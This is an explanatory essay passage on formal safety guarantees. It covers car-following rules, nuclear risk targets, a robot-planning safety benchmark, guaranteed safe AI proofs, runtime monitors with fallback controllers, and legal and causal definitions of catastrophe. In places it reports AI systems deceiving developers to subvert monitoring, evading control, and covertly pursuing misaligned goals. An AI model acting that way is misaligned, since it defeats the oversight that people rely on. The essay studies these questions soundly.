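The proof that the rear car never hits the front one has the same structure as the proof for the tank. A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. As soon as it becomes dangerous, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to brake by at least b after the response time. By the definition of d, this response prevents a crash until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the argument then repeats. With several cars nearby, the system computes an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof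 of the following-distance rule.

### What the caution costs

Most of the caution in RSS comes from the values people put into the formula, as a few choices at 30 m/s show.

| Assumptions | Minimum safe distance |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 79 m |
| Same, but the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 39 m |
| Response 0.75 s, acceleration 3 m/s², both cars brake at 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| As in the example, but the front car can stop instantly | 135 m |

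If cars are five metres long, a lane in which everybody keeps 79 metres apart carries about 1,280 cars an hour, 23% fewer than the 1,660 it carries at 60 metres. With the values in the second row, RSS would allow cars to drive closer together than the two-second rule does. The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than the chosen value. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high value makes the proof cover more real situations but leads to extremely defensive driving, so they want regulators to set the values.

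*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replayed 6,146 car-following episodes from Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes, and found the original RSS rule overly conservative. A modified version allowed higher speeds and smaller gaps. Even so, RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe. *Vision Zero* (2019), from Mobileye, argues, by contrast, that a variant of the rule could eliminate crashes caused by drivers' decisions without reducing traffic flow, provided that everyone complies.

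Precautionary braking can even cause a crash. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, simulated cars cutting in on a motorway. In some cases, a much slower car drifts gradually across from the next lane. If the faster car keeps its speed, it is already past when the slower car enters its lane. A car that follows RSS brakes to prevent a rear-end crash, so it is still alongside when the slower car moves over, and the two collide sideways. None of the other three models had this problem.

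The formula also needs accurate inputs. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) stresses that a car must measure its surroundings correctly and know physical quantities such as each vehicle's braking ability. It adds that changes in the surroundings can create an unsafe situation even when every car has followed the rules.

### The rule in later standards

The formula has not become a general legal requirement, but the practice of stating assumptions openly has spread. In 2022 the engineering institute IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard listing behaviour by other road users that a safety model must take into account. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and the IEEE working group says that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), an amendment has added more scenarios and road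 users. The group's eight active voting companies include Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox, but not Mobileye.

Regulators have preferred to compare automated cars with people. UN Regulation 157, adopted for slow motorway driving, requires an automated car to avoid any crash that its simulated "competent and careful" human driver would avoid. As Mattas and colleagues explain, this kind of requirement sets a level of performance and lets manufacturers decide how the car should drive. RSS prescribes how the car should drive, and a badly chosen rule of that kind can force every manufacturer into the same mistake.

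The first global rules for fully driverless systems followed in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must pose no unreasonable risk and match or exceed a competent human driver. Neither condition is a formal predicate. According to a record on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told a UN session in March that they relied less on strict pass/fail criteria than on safety management, in-service monitoring and a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

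RSS is still used as one tool among several. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats its thresholds as one way to measure whether a car stays within a safe envelope. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS as an auxiliary check when deciding whether a simulated crash was the automated car's fault. Its main reference is a model with graded braking, which fits human drivers better than a switch between safe and unsafe. Although cars have simple physics and a published proof, regulators did not base their approval on the proof.

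### Core damage in nuclear plants

The harm a reactor accident does to the public depends on the wind and the evacuation, and may include cancers that appear decades later. Nuclear engineers therefore concentrate on an earlier event that is easier to calculate. This event is **core damage**, in which the reactor core loses its cooling and heats up so much that analysts expect severe damage to much of the fuel. In simulations they often use a simple threshold for it, such as a peak temperature of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

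The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986 that limit the risk to people living near a nuclear plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer from other causes, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying in other kinds of accidents. These goals are hard to check, so the Commission's staff instead use limits on how often two events occur. Core damage should occur less than once per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once per 100,000 years.

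Core damage is usually a conservative stand-in for a harmful release of radioactive material. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the small releases had no detectable effect on public health. Core damage does not cover every harmful release, however, because spent fuel in a storage pool can release radioactive material while the core is intact.

Operating experience gives a rough check on the target. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Those reactors differed in design and regulation, so the comparison does not show that any particular American estimate is wrong. But three of the five cores were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors. Treating those failures as independent would have badly underestimated the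 risk.

### Robots that have to infer the danger

In aircraft, cars and reactors, engineers specify the dangerous conditions before the machine operates. The DESPITE benchmark tests planners that must infer these conditions themselves. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 12,279 robot tasks written in a formal planning language. Each task lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes.

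In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach, whereas the safe plan puts it in a drawer. Formally, the action "place the knife on the table" has a danger condition, "a child is near the table". If the condition is true when the robot acts, a danger counter goes up by one. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero, which a program can check without human judgment.

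The models were given the facts, including that a child was near the table, but not the danger conditions or the counter. The main test covered 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best planner, failed to reach the goal in only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest overall, but nearly one in five of its workable plans still triggered a danger. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did. The team ran the commercial models in November 2025, so the rates do not cover the stronger models released since.

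Among 18 openly available models, success at reaching the goal ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose strongly with size. Caution was scored separately by checking whether each plan avoided danger, even if the robot could not have carried it out. The same models scored between 38% and 57% on caution, and size made little difference. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. Three commercial reasoning models scored much higher on caution, at 71% to 81%. This suggests that training can improve caution, but their makers have not published enough detail to show how.

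Breaches of privacy and social norms were harder for the models to recognise than physical dangers, even though those tasks needed shorter plans. One robot interrupted a church service to make a delivery, and no sensor can detect bad timing the way it can detect a spill or a collision.

A conventional planning program had found a safe plan for every task in the benchmark once it had the danger condition, so these failures do not show that formal danger conditions are ineffective. The hard part was knowing the condition, which was also a problem when the benchmark was built. A language model drafted 33,728 tasks, and automated checks rejected 46% of them. Human reviewers then rejected about a third of the rest, often because the logic was questionable or the danger description was incomplete. They rejected 55% of the tasks based on social norms. Each condition covered a single small scene,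 usually with about five actions, and a definition of catastrophe would have to cover far more.

### Which conditions an open-ended system lacks

The successes depend more on the controller's job than on how clever it is. An AI system that doses chlorine through a filter has the same few pumps as any other controller, and the proof for the tank still applies. An open-ended system, such as an agent that runs a business or does research over the internet, has few of these advantages.

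Engineers knew the physics in advance. Newton's laws give a car's stopping distance, and engineers can measure the remaining uncertainties, such as the condition of the brakes and the road surface. No comparable equations describe how voters, investors or rival AI systems will respond to an agent's actions. A learned world model may predict some of these responses, but Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that prediction is not enough for safety assurance. A model may learn that crashes are more common in poor visibility without capturing how worsening visibility or a degraded sensor affects safety. Such models also tend to leave out the assumptions and limits on uncertainty that a proof must state.

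The machines also have few **actuators**, the parts through which a controller affects the world. ACAS X chooses from 16 vertical advisories, and a car can steer, brake or accelerate. An engineer can filter each of these. An agent with a computer can send any message and run any program, so a filter on its outputs would have to predict how people and other systems will respond.

Short horizons help as well. The ACAS X counterexample unfolds in about 20 seconds, and a car at motorway speed can stop in less than ten. The chlorine proof covers all future time, but the engineer has to predict only one step ahead, because an invariant that every step preserves will continue to hold. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to have this property, and they warn of "butterfly effects", in which an apparently innocent action leads to an accident much later. A gradual loss of human influence over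 the economy would consist largely of such actions, and nobody has identified a quantity that an engineer could check at every step to rule out that loss.

Lastly, engineers learn from accidents. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure came from crash statistics, and Fukushima exposed a shared weakness that analysts could then look for elsewhere. No such record exists for catastrophes that end humanity, and people cannot build one by trial and error. Smaller AI accidents can reveal some ways a disaster could happen, but they do not show how often to expect one.

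Engineers in these industries build safety cases rather than relying on a proof or a test alone. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases that begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI because it starts when a model is ready for release and relies on evaluators having found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that a bird-strike test is only one part of the argument for its safety.

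## From a predicate to a bound on real-world risk

In a safety case for an AI system, a formal proof would support a claim such as "the probability of a catastrophe this year is at most one in a million". A proof can establish such a claim about a world model. Whether the claim also holds for the real world depends on how well the model fits it, and most of the dispute about guaranteed safe AI is about that fit.

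### The formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define the policy, the world model, the safety specification and the verifier as functions.

| Object | Inputs → output | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | (O × A)* × O → Δ(A) | Takes all readings and doses so far and returns the odds of each possible next set of doses |
| World model m | S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) | Takes the current state and doses and returns a set of distributions over the next readings and state |
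| Specification ψ | Π × M → [0, 1] | Takes a policy and a model and returns a score |
| Verifier V | Π × M → P([0, 1]) | Takes the same two inputs and returns a range for that score |

S, A and O are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. Π and M are the sets of all policies and all world models. The expression (O × A)* × O stands for any history of observations and actions that ends with an observation. Δ means "a probability distribution over" and P means "a set of".

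In the earlier chlorine example, the score was the probability that the trajectory satisfies the predicate. Because the model returns a set of distributions, there may be many such probabilities, and a cautious specification uses the lowest. If chlorine stays at or below 4 mg/L all year with probability 0.99999 under one distribution and 0.9999 under another, the score is 0.9999.

The verifier may not be able to find this number exactly. If it can show only that the score is between 0.9997 and 1, the city can rely only on the lower figure. If the city required 0.9999, it would have to reject the policy, even though the policy meets that requirement in the model.

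Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and think strong guarantees need at least Level 8. Ordinary tests are near the bottom. Level 6 methods would cover every possible input if they ran forever, but may have missed a way to fail whenever someone stops them. At Level 8, engineers can calculate how much the search has not yet covered. Level 9 gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure in the model, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to follow. With formal proofs, Level 9 is enough, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that no person understands.

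### Six levels of world model

The same paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The waterworks examples are again only illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions are hidden in the training data | A controller trained on past readings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The neural network that imitates EPANET |
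| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already have | A system that proposes models of the pipes and has to give enough weight to EPANET's equations |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | EPANET with probabilities for demand, after engineers have checked every part |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Equations for flow and decay that someone has derived from physics |
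| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | "The controller never orders a dose above 0.3 mg/L" |

Levels 0 and 5 both use no model, for opposite reasons. A Level 5 guarantee cannot fail because of a mistaken model, but it can cover very little. In the example, the guarantee limits the dose but not the chlorine at the taps.

One system can combine several levels. For example, engineers might have a proof about a sensor's electronics but only a rough model of the people who drink the water. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

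People would probably need machine learning to build a world model of a complex environment. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* points to research on models with a measurable abstraction error, the gap between the simplified model and the system it represents. Engineers could widen the range of the model's predictions to allow for that error, but the error may be larger in unfamiliar conditions than in those where it was measured.

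### Models that allow too much

A model does not have to be exact to support a valid proof. Take the single chlorine tank again, and suppose that the engineers know only that between 5% and 10% of the chlorine decays in each time step. They can write this ignorance into the model:

next x = (1 − d)x + u + w, where d may be anything from 0.05 to 0.10 and may change at every step.

With a constant dose u of 0.15 and a disturbance w of at most 0.05, a tank whose chlorine level x is 4 mg/L can reach at most 0.95 × 4 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 4 at the next step. A tank that starts at or below 4 therefore never exceeds it. The proof holds for the real tank as long as its decay rate stays within the range.

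This model is a **sound abstraction** because it allows everything the real tank can do and possibly more. In general, each detailed state corresponds to one or more simplified states. Whenever the detailed system can move from x to x′, the simplified model must be able to move from any state that corresponds to x to one that corresponds to x′. Every real trajectory then has a counterpart in the model, so if no trajectory in the model reaches an unsafe state, no real one does either. If the model is probabilistic, it must never understate the chance of an unsafe outcome.

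The drawback is false alarms. With a constant dose of 0.30, some of the model's trajectories climb towards 7 mg/L, so the verifier rejects the policy. But that dose is safe if the real decay rate is 10% and the tank starts at or below 3.5.

A mistake in the other direction is much worse. Suppose the engineers assume that exactly 10% decays when the true figure is 5%. They can then prove that a constant dose of 0.30 keeps the tank at or below 3.5, while the real tank settles at around 6. The proof is valid, but it doesn't apply to the real tank because the model excludes the true decay rate.

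*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, says that the world model needs to be accurate but not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague, but it can still be correct, and that may be all the specification requires.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build an accurate, interpretable model of human behaviour, and note that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest giving the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The waterworks model, for example, would allow each household to draw any amount of water its pipe can carry, rather than predict how much it draws.

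This works well when people can do only a few relevant things, but it is less promising when an AI system talks to them. In a comment on the same defence, one sceptic asked how anybody would produce a sound model of human psychology. A model that let people respond to a message in any way would be sound, but it would also allow catastrophic responses to almost every message, so a verifier could approve little.

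### When nobody knows the probability

Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called Knightian uncertainty. Suppose experts agree only that, under a certain policy, the chance of a deadly contamination this year is between one in a million and one in a thousand. The set of probability distributions they cannot rule out is a **credal set**. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set, so the city can guarantee only that the risk is at most one in a thousand.

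Averaging the two ends would give a risk of about one in 2,000, but that figure depends on weighting them equally, which by assumption nobody can justify. The cautious rule, though, has the awkward consequence that only evidence ruling out the high end can improve the guarantee, so evidence that the risk might be as low as one in a billion would not help.

A wide range is also a bigger problem over longer periods. If the same range applied to each day instead of the whole year, the chance of at least one contamination in 365 days would be anywhere from about 0.04% to 31%, so a policy that looked fairly safe for a day would have no useful guarantee for a year.

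### A certificate for a probability

Checking every possible trajectory is out of the question for most models, and impossible when there are infinitely many. A **supermartingale certificate** avoids this by giving each state a number V, with three properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every catastrophic state.
- From any other state, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its value now.

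The probability of ever reaching a catastrophic state is then at most the value of V at the start. This kind of barrier certificate can bound a risk that nobody can eliminate, whereas the one for the chlorine tank ruled out a breach completely.

Imagine that a town has ten units of water in reserve. Each day the reserve rises by one unit with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4, and the catastrophe is that it runs dry. For a reserve of n units, let

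V(n) = (2/3)ⁿ.

V is never negative, and V(0) = 1. The expected value after a day is 0.6 × (2/3)ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals (2/3)ⁿ, so V never rises in expectation. The probability that the town ever runs out is therefore at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. With 35 units it would be less than one in a million.

The bound holds because V starts at 0.017 and cannot rise on average. A true risk of 5% would contradict this, because V is at least 1 whenever the reserve runs dry and is never negative otherwise, so its average would eventually have to reach at least 0.05.

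Abate and Ichtchenko's *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses the same formula in a casino example to calculate the chance that a gambler in debt ever becomes solvent again. They also use a standard theorem that if a policy stays safe with probability at least p, then some certificate V starts at or below 1 − p. Their new results extend this completeness result to a much larger class of conditions on infinite trajectories, including "after every failure, the supply eventually returns". For systems with countably many states, the certified probability can be arbitrarily close to the true one.

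The theorem guarantees that a certificate exists but does not supply one. The exact probability of catastrophe from each state always works, but that is what the engineers wanted to know. In practice they search for a simpler function, which may give a looser bound. For the water reserve, V(n) = (3/4)ⁿ also meets the three conditions, but it proves only that the risk is at most 5.6%.

A certificate can also cover a credal set. If the town knows only that the reserve rises with a probability between 0.55 and 0.65, then V(n) = (9/11)ⁿ works for every value in that range, even if the value changes from day to day. The bound for a reserve of ten units is now about 13%. If the range extends down to 0.5, there is no useful bound on the risk of ever running out, because a reserve that is equally likely to rise or fall is certain to reach zero eventually.

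In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) automate the search for certificates that hold across a range of unknown parameters. They treat each parameter as part of the state that never changes, which lets them reuse existing methods. In one version of their guarantee, the policy may depend on the true value of the parameter. This is a limitation for a waterworks whose controller does not know the decay rate, because each possible rate might have a safe policy without any one policy being safe for all of them. Their prototype handles several random-walk examples, which are far simpler than a city's pipes or its economy.

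### What model error does to the guarantee

So far, every bound has assumed that the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues add a simple correction in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, then people should believe that it will meet the specification in reality with probability at least

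(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per hour, the guarantee for a year of 8,760 hours is 0.999999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 99.13%. A stronger proof cannot raise this, because the calculation already assumes that the policy never fails in the model. The real risk may well be lower than 0.87%, since a wrong model does not always lead to a catastrophe, but the proof provides no information about what will happen once the model is wrong.

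Limiting the risk to an average of one catastrophe per thousand years, or 0.1% a year, would require an hourly error rate of about 1.1 in ten million.

| Period | Guarantee if ε is 1 in a million per hour | Guarantee if ε is about 1.1 in ten million per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 99.98% | 99.998% |
| One year | 99.13% | 99.9% |
| One century | 42% | 90% |
| One thousand years | 0.02% | 37% |

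This explains part of the appeal of short guarantees. A new proof every week does not help by itself, because 52 weekly guarantees of 99.98% multiply to about 99% over the year. It helps if people check between proofs for signs that the model is wrong and fix it.

The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from the verifier's proof. To be 95% confident that errors occur less than once per million hours, engineers would need about three million error-free hours of operation, or some 340 years. Many copies of a system could collect those hours faster, but only if their errors were independent. Errors at a hundred waterworks would not be independent if they all came from the same mistaken equation.

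The formula also treats errors as accidents that might begin in any hour, but many models are wrong from the start. If there is a 1% chance that the engineers have left out an important pipe, no guarantee can exceed 99%, even for the first hour. Past error rates also may not apply to a powerful system, since its own actions can create new conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues say people should assume that they will.

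### The objection that proofs are only about models

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that guaranteed safe AI doesn't solve the safety problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why.

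Andrew Dickson makes the case in more detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so removing every software fault would leave about 80% of the risk.

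The gap is wider for living things. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, which Dickson describes as close to the limit of the field. Predicting whether an arbitrary new virus will harm people would require far more. Dickson adds that even a perfect simulation needs detailed measurements of its starting point, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

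Sound abstraction answers part of this. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens does not require simulating a human body. A model also does not need a precise starting point if it allows for every starting point consistent with the measurements. But these replies narrow the question or widen the model. A proof about known pathogens does not rule out a new one, and Dickson's examples are strongest against guarantees that try to cover every kind of harm.

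Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that any method for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world. Someone who trusts a test, for instance, assumes that the system will meet similar conditions in use. A world model makes such assumptions explicit, so engineers and regulators can dispute them. This is a good reason to write them down, but an explicit assumption can still be false. A team might record that its test system is cut off from the internet when a mistake in the settings has left it connected.

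They also argue that an AI system could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if it could predict the world reliably, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible by the time such a system exists. That may be right about prediction, but a guarantee needs a model that people can audit, and the dangerous system's own model might be accurate but completely opaque. A system can also do great damage with a poor understanding of the world, just as a careless person can start a forest fire.

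### Watching for a wrong model

The defenders accept that the model may become inaccurate, so they would add a monitor that compares its predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup when the two disagree. At the waterworks, if a chlorine reading fell outside the predicted range, the monitor could stop the AI controller and return the pumps to a fixed schedule. The backup has to be able to bring the system to a safe state, because switching a system off can be dangerous, as with a car on a motorway.

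Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but wrote, in a comment on the defence, that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is too strong if the guarantee is conditional, because the proof then shows that the system is safe as long as certain assumptions hold, and a monitor checks some of them. The comment is a fair criticism of anyone who presents the proof as sufficient by itself. Hatfield-Dodds also dismissed the claim that useful sound models are feasible and asked for a working demonstration.

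A backup can make the proof easier too. In one design, the verifier has to show only that, for the next two steps or so, the backup will still be able to rescue the system, rather than that the advanced controller is safe over a long period. If the advanced controller is about to take the system out of the region from which rescue is possible, the backup takes over. The long-term guarantee then depends on the backup, which can be simple enough for engineers to analyse fully.

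This requires a fallback that works and enough warning to use it. A pump can return to a fixed schedule within minutes, although the water already in the pipes will still reach the taps. If an AI system has released a pathogen or published a persuasive lie, no backup controller can reverse that. The monitor can also detect only what its sensors measure. In the chlorine simulation, no sensor measures the contamination itself, so an outbreak could begin while every chlorine reading was still within the predicted range.

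## Defining catastrophe by harm, losses and a baseline

A verifier can bound the probability of a catastrophe only after somebody has defined "catastrophe". Lawmakers have defined it by the number of deaths and the financial losses in dollars. Other definitions are based on whether an event caused people to be worse off than they should have been, or on a comparison between what an AI system does and what would have happened without it. These definitions classify some important cases differently, such as a gradual loss of human control in which nobody dies.

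### Counting deaths and dollars

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires their developers to assess "catastrophic risk". In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to either of these losses:

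- death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The loss must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

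New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and list, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a March 2026 amendment aligned the act's key definitions with California's. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

To turn this into a predicate on trajectories, one can leave out the words about risk, since the safety specification already has a limit on probability. A trajectory is then catastrophic if it contains an incident i for which

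(N(i) > 50 or D(i) > $1 billion) and K(i).

N is the number of people killed or seriously injured, and D is the property loss. K is true if the model did one of the listed things and materially contributed to the loss.

Suppose an AI system attacks a hundred hospitals in a year and kills 50 people in each attack. If each attack counts as a separate incident, the predicate is false because no incident killed more than 50 people, even though 5,000 died in total. A system that stole $900 million on each of a thousand occasions would also stay within the limit, despite taking $900 billion in total.

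MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have handled this better. The draft set a higher threshold, more than 100 people, but applied it to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a hundred attacks under one plan would probably have counted together. The final law halved the threshold and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct". Neither state's list of definitions includes "incident", so a court may have to decide whether attacks by many copies of one model are one incident or many, but a verifier would need to know that in advance.

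The definition excludes a slow loss of human control if nobody is hurt and no property is lost. Evading control is on the list of conduct, but it counts only if the casualties or losses exceed the threshold. If people willingly hand over one decision after another, the AI system has not even evaded their control.

Both laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. One kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, requires no casualties. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and catastrophic risk is defined by the same thresholds.

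Lawmakers wrote these definitions to decide what developers must disclose, and a gap in a disclosure law is easier to repair than a gap in the specification of a system already running. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to that year's OpenAI hack. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap AI systems' development of their own successors. These recommendations are not law. The cap would restrict one route to a catastrophe, regardless of the losses so far.

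### A safety case without a definition

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing misaligned goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" in it. Elsewhere, the company had described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which harms qualify.

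The reviewers could not assess the claim without knowing what scale of harm it covered, so they wrote their own definition: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold but not theirs.

With an explicit threshold, readers can also check the reviewers' own argument. Google DeepMind claimed that an AI system under ordinary oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm. The reviewers offered two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software deployment sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike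 outage meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss is less than half their financial threshold.

California's definition would not cover either mistake if an AI system had made it, because the definition's list of conduct does not include honest errors. Someone writing a specification might therefore drop the list and limit total deaths in any twelve months, which would also cover the hundred hospital attacks. But this limit would forbid a fleet of automated cars that causes 60 deaths a year, even if the fleet replaced human drivers who caused 600, because the predicate counts deaths without comparing them with what would have happened otherwise.

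### Harm as a cause of something worse

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a more exact account in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). They start with a causal model, a set of variables and equations describing how each variable depends on the others. They add a utility u(o), which measures how good outcome o is for a particular person, and a **default utility** d, which is the utility that person should be able to expect.

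An event x that leads to outcome o harms the person if two conditions hold:

1. u(o) < d.
2. There is an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

For example, the waterworks controller detects contamination on its way to one district. It has three options.

| Action | Result for a resident | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Add extra chlorine | Safe water that tastes bad | 0.8 |
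| Shut off the district | Two days without tap water | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | Serious illness | 0.1 |

The controller shuts off the district, which leaves the resident with a utility of 0.6. Extra chlorine would have given 0.8, so the second condition holds. Whether the controller harmed the resident then depends on the default, even though the facts and the causal model stay the same. If residents are entitled to normal service, the default is 1 and the controller harmed the resident. If they can expect only to stay healthy during an outbreak, the default is 0.5 and it did not.

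Beckers and his co-authors discuss a similar case, in which an automated car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision and injures its driver. Their definition lets the driver and the manufacturer state their disagreement precisely, as one about d. But it takes d as an input, so somebody still has to choose it.

### Why a simple counterfactual is not enough

Under a simpler definition, an event harms people if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition to the waterworks requires knowing what the controller would have done instead. The shutdown helped the residents compared with doing nothing, but harmed them compared with adding chlorine.

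The simple definition also has trouble when a system fails to provide a benefit. Suppose the controller could add fluoride to protect people's teeth but doesn't. Residents would have been better off if it had, so the simple definition counts this as harm if it covers omissions. The causal definition doesn't count it as harm if the default is the residents' present health. This difference matters for a powerful system because there will always be many good things it could do but isn't doing.

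A harder case involves two AI systems. System A cuts off a hospital's water. If it had not, system B would have done so a minute later. Let A, B and O be 1 if, respectively, the first system acts, the second system acts and the hospital loses its water:

B = 1 − A
O = max(A, B)

The actual values are A = 1, B = 0 and O = 1. If A had been 0, B would have been 1 and the hospital would still have lost its water, so by the simple definition system A did no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a definition of causation that allows some variables to be held at their actual values. With B held at 0, changing A to 0 gives O = 0, so system A's action caused the loss. It harmed the patients if the default is a working water supply.

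*Counterfactual Harm* (2022), by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, measures how much worse off people are than they would have been under a default action. Under this definition, a developer could defend a dangerous system by pointing out that a competitor's would have done the same damage. If system A closes a valve, but system B would have closed it had A taken its default action of leaving it alone, the measured harm from A's action is zero.

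Neither definition specifies how much harm amounts to a catastrophe. In *Quantifying Harm* (2023), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their account to degrees of harm and to groups, and show that adding up everyone's expected harm can give inappropriate answers. Their account avoids the problem of the hundred hospital attacks, because each victim is harmed no matter how anyone groups the attacks into incidents. Whether a slow loss of control counts as harm depends on the utilities. People who are healthy, rich and powerless have suffered no harm if the utilities measure only health and income, but they have been harmed if the default includes having a say in the future.

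### The extra risk compared with doing nothing

A specification can also compare probabilities. In the thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". One way to write this is

P(H | π) − P(H | ∅) ≤ ε,

where H is the harmful outcome, π is the AI system's policy and ∅ stands for doing nothing.

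If the waterworks has a 2% chance of an outbreak each year without the AI controller and a 0.5% chance with it, the controller meets a limit ε on added risk for any ε of zero or more. An absolute limit of one in a million would reject it, even though it prevents three-quarters of outbreaks. The limit on added risk would also allow the automated cars that reduce deaths from 600 to 60. It rejects only departures from the baseline that increase risk by more than ε, whereas penalising every departure would also discourage improvements.

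The comparison has to hold separately for each distribution in a credal set. Suppose experts cannot choose between two distributions, and the controller lowers the risk from 10% to 1% under the first but raises it from 1% to 10% under the second. The worst-case risk is 10% with or without the controller, so comparing only the worst cases would suggest that the controller adds no risk, even though it adds nine percentage points if the second distribution is right.

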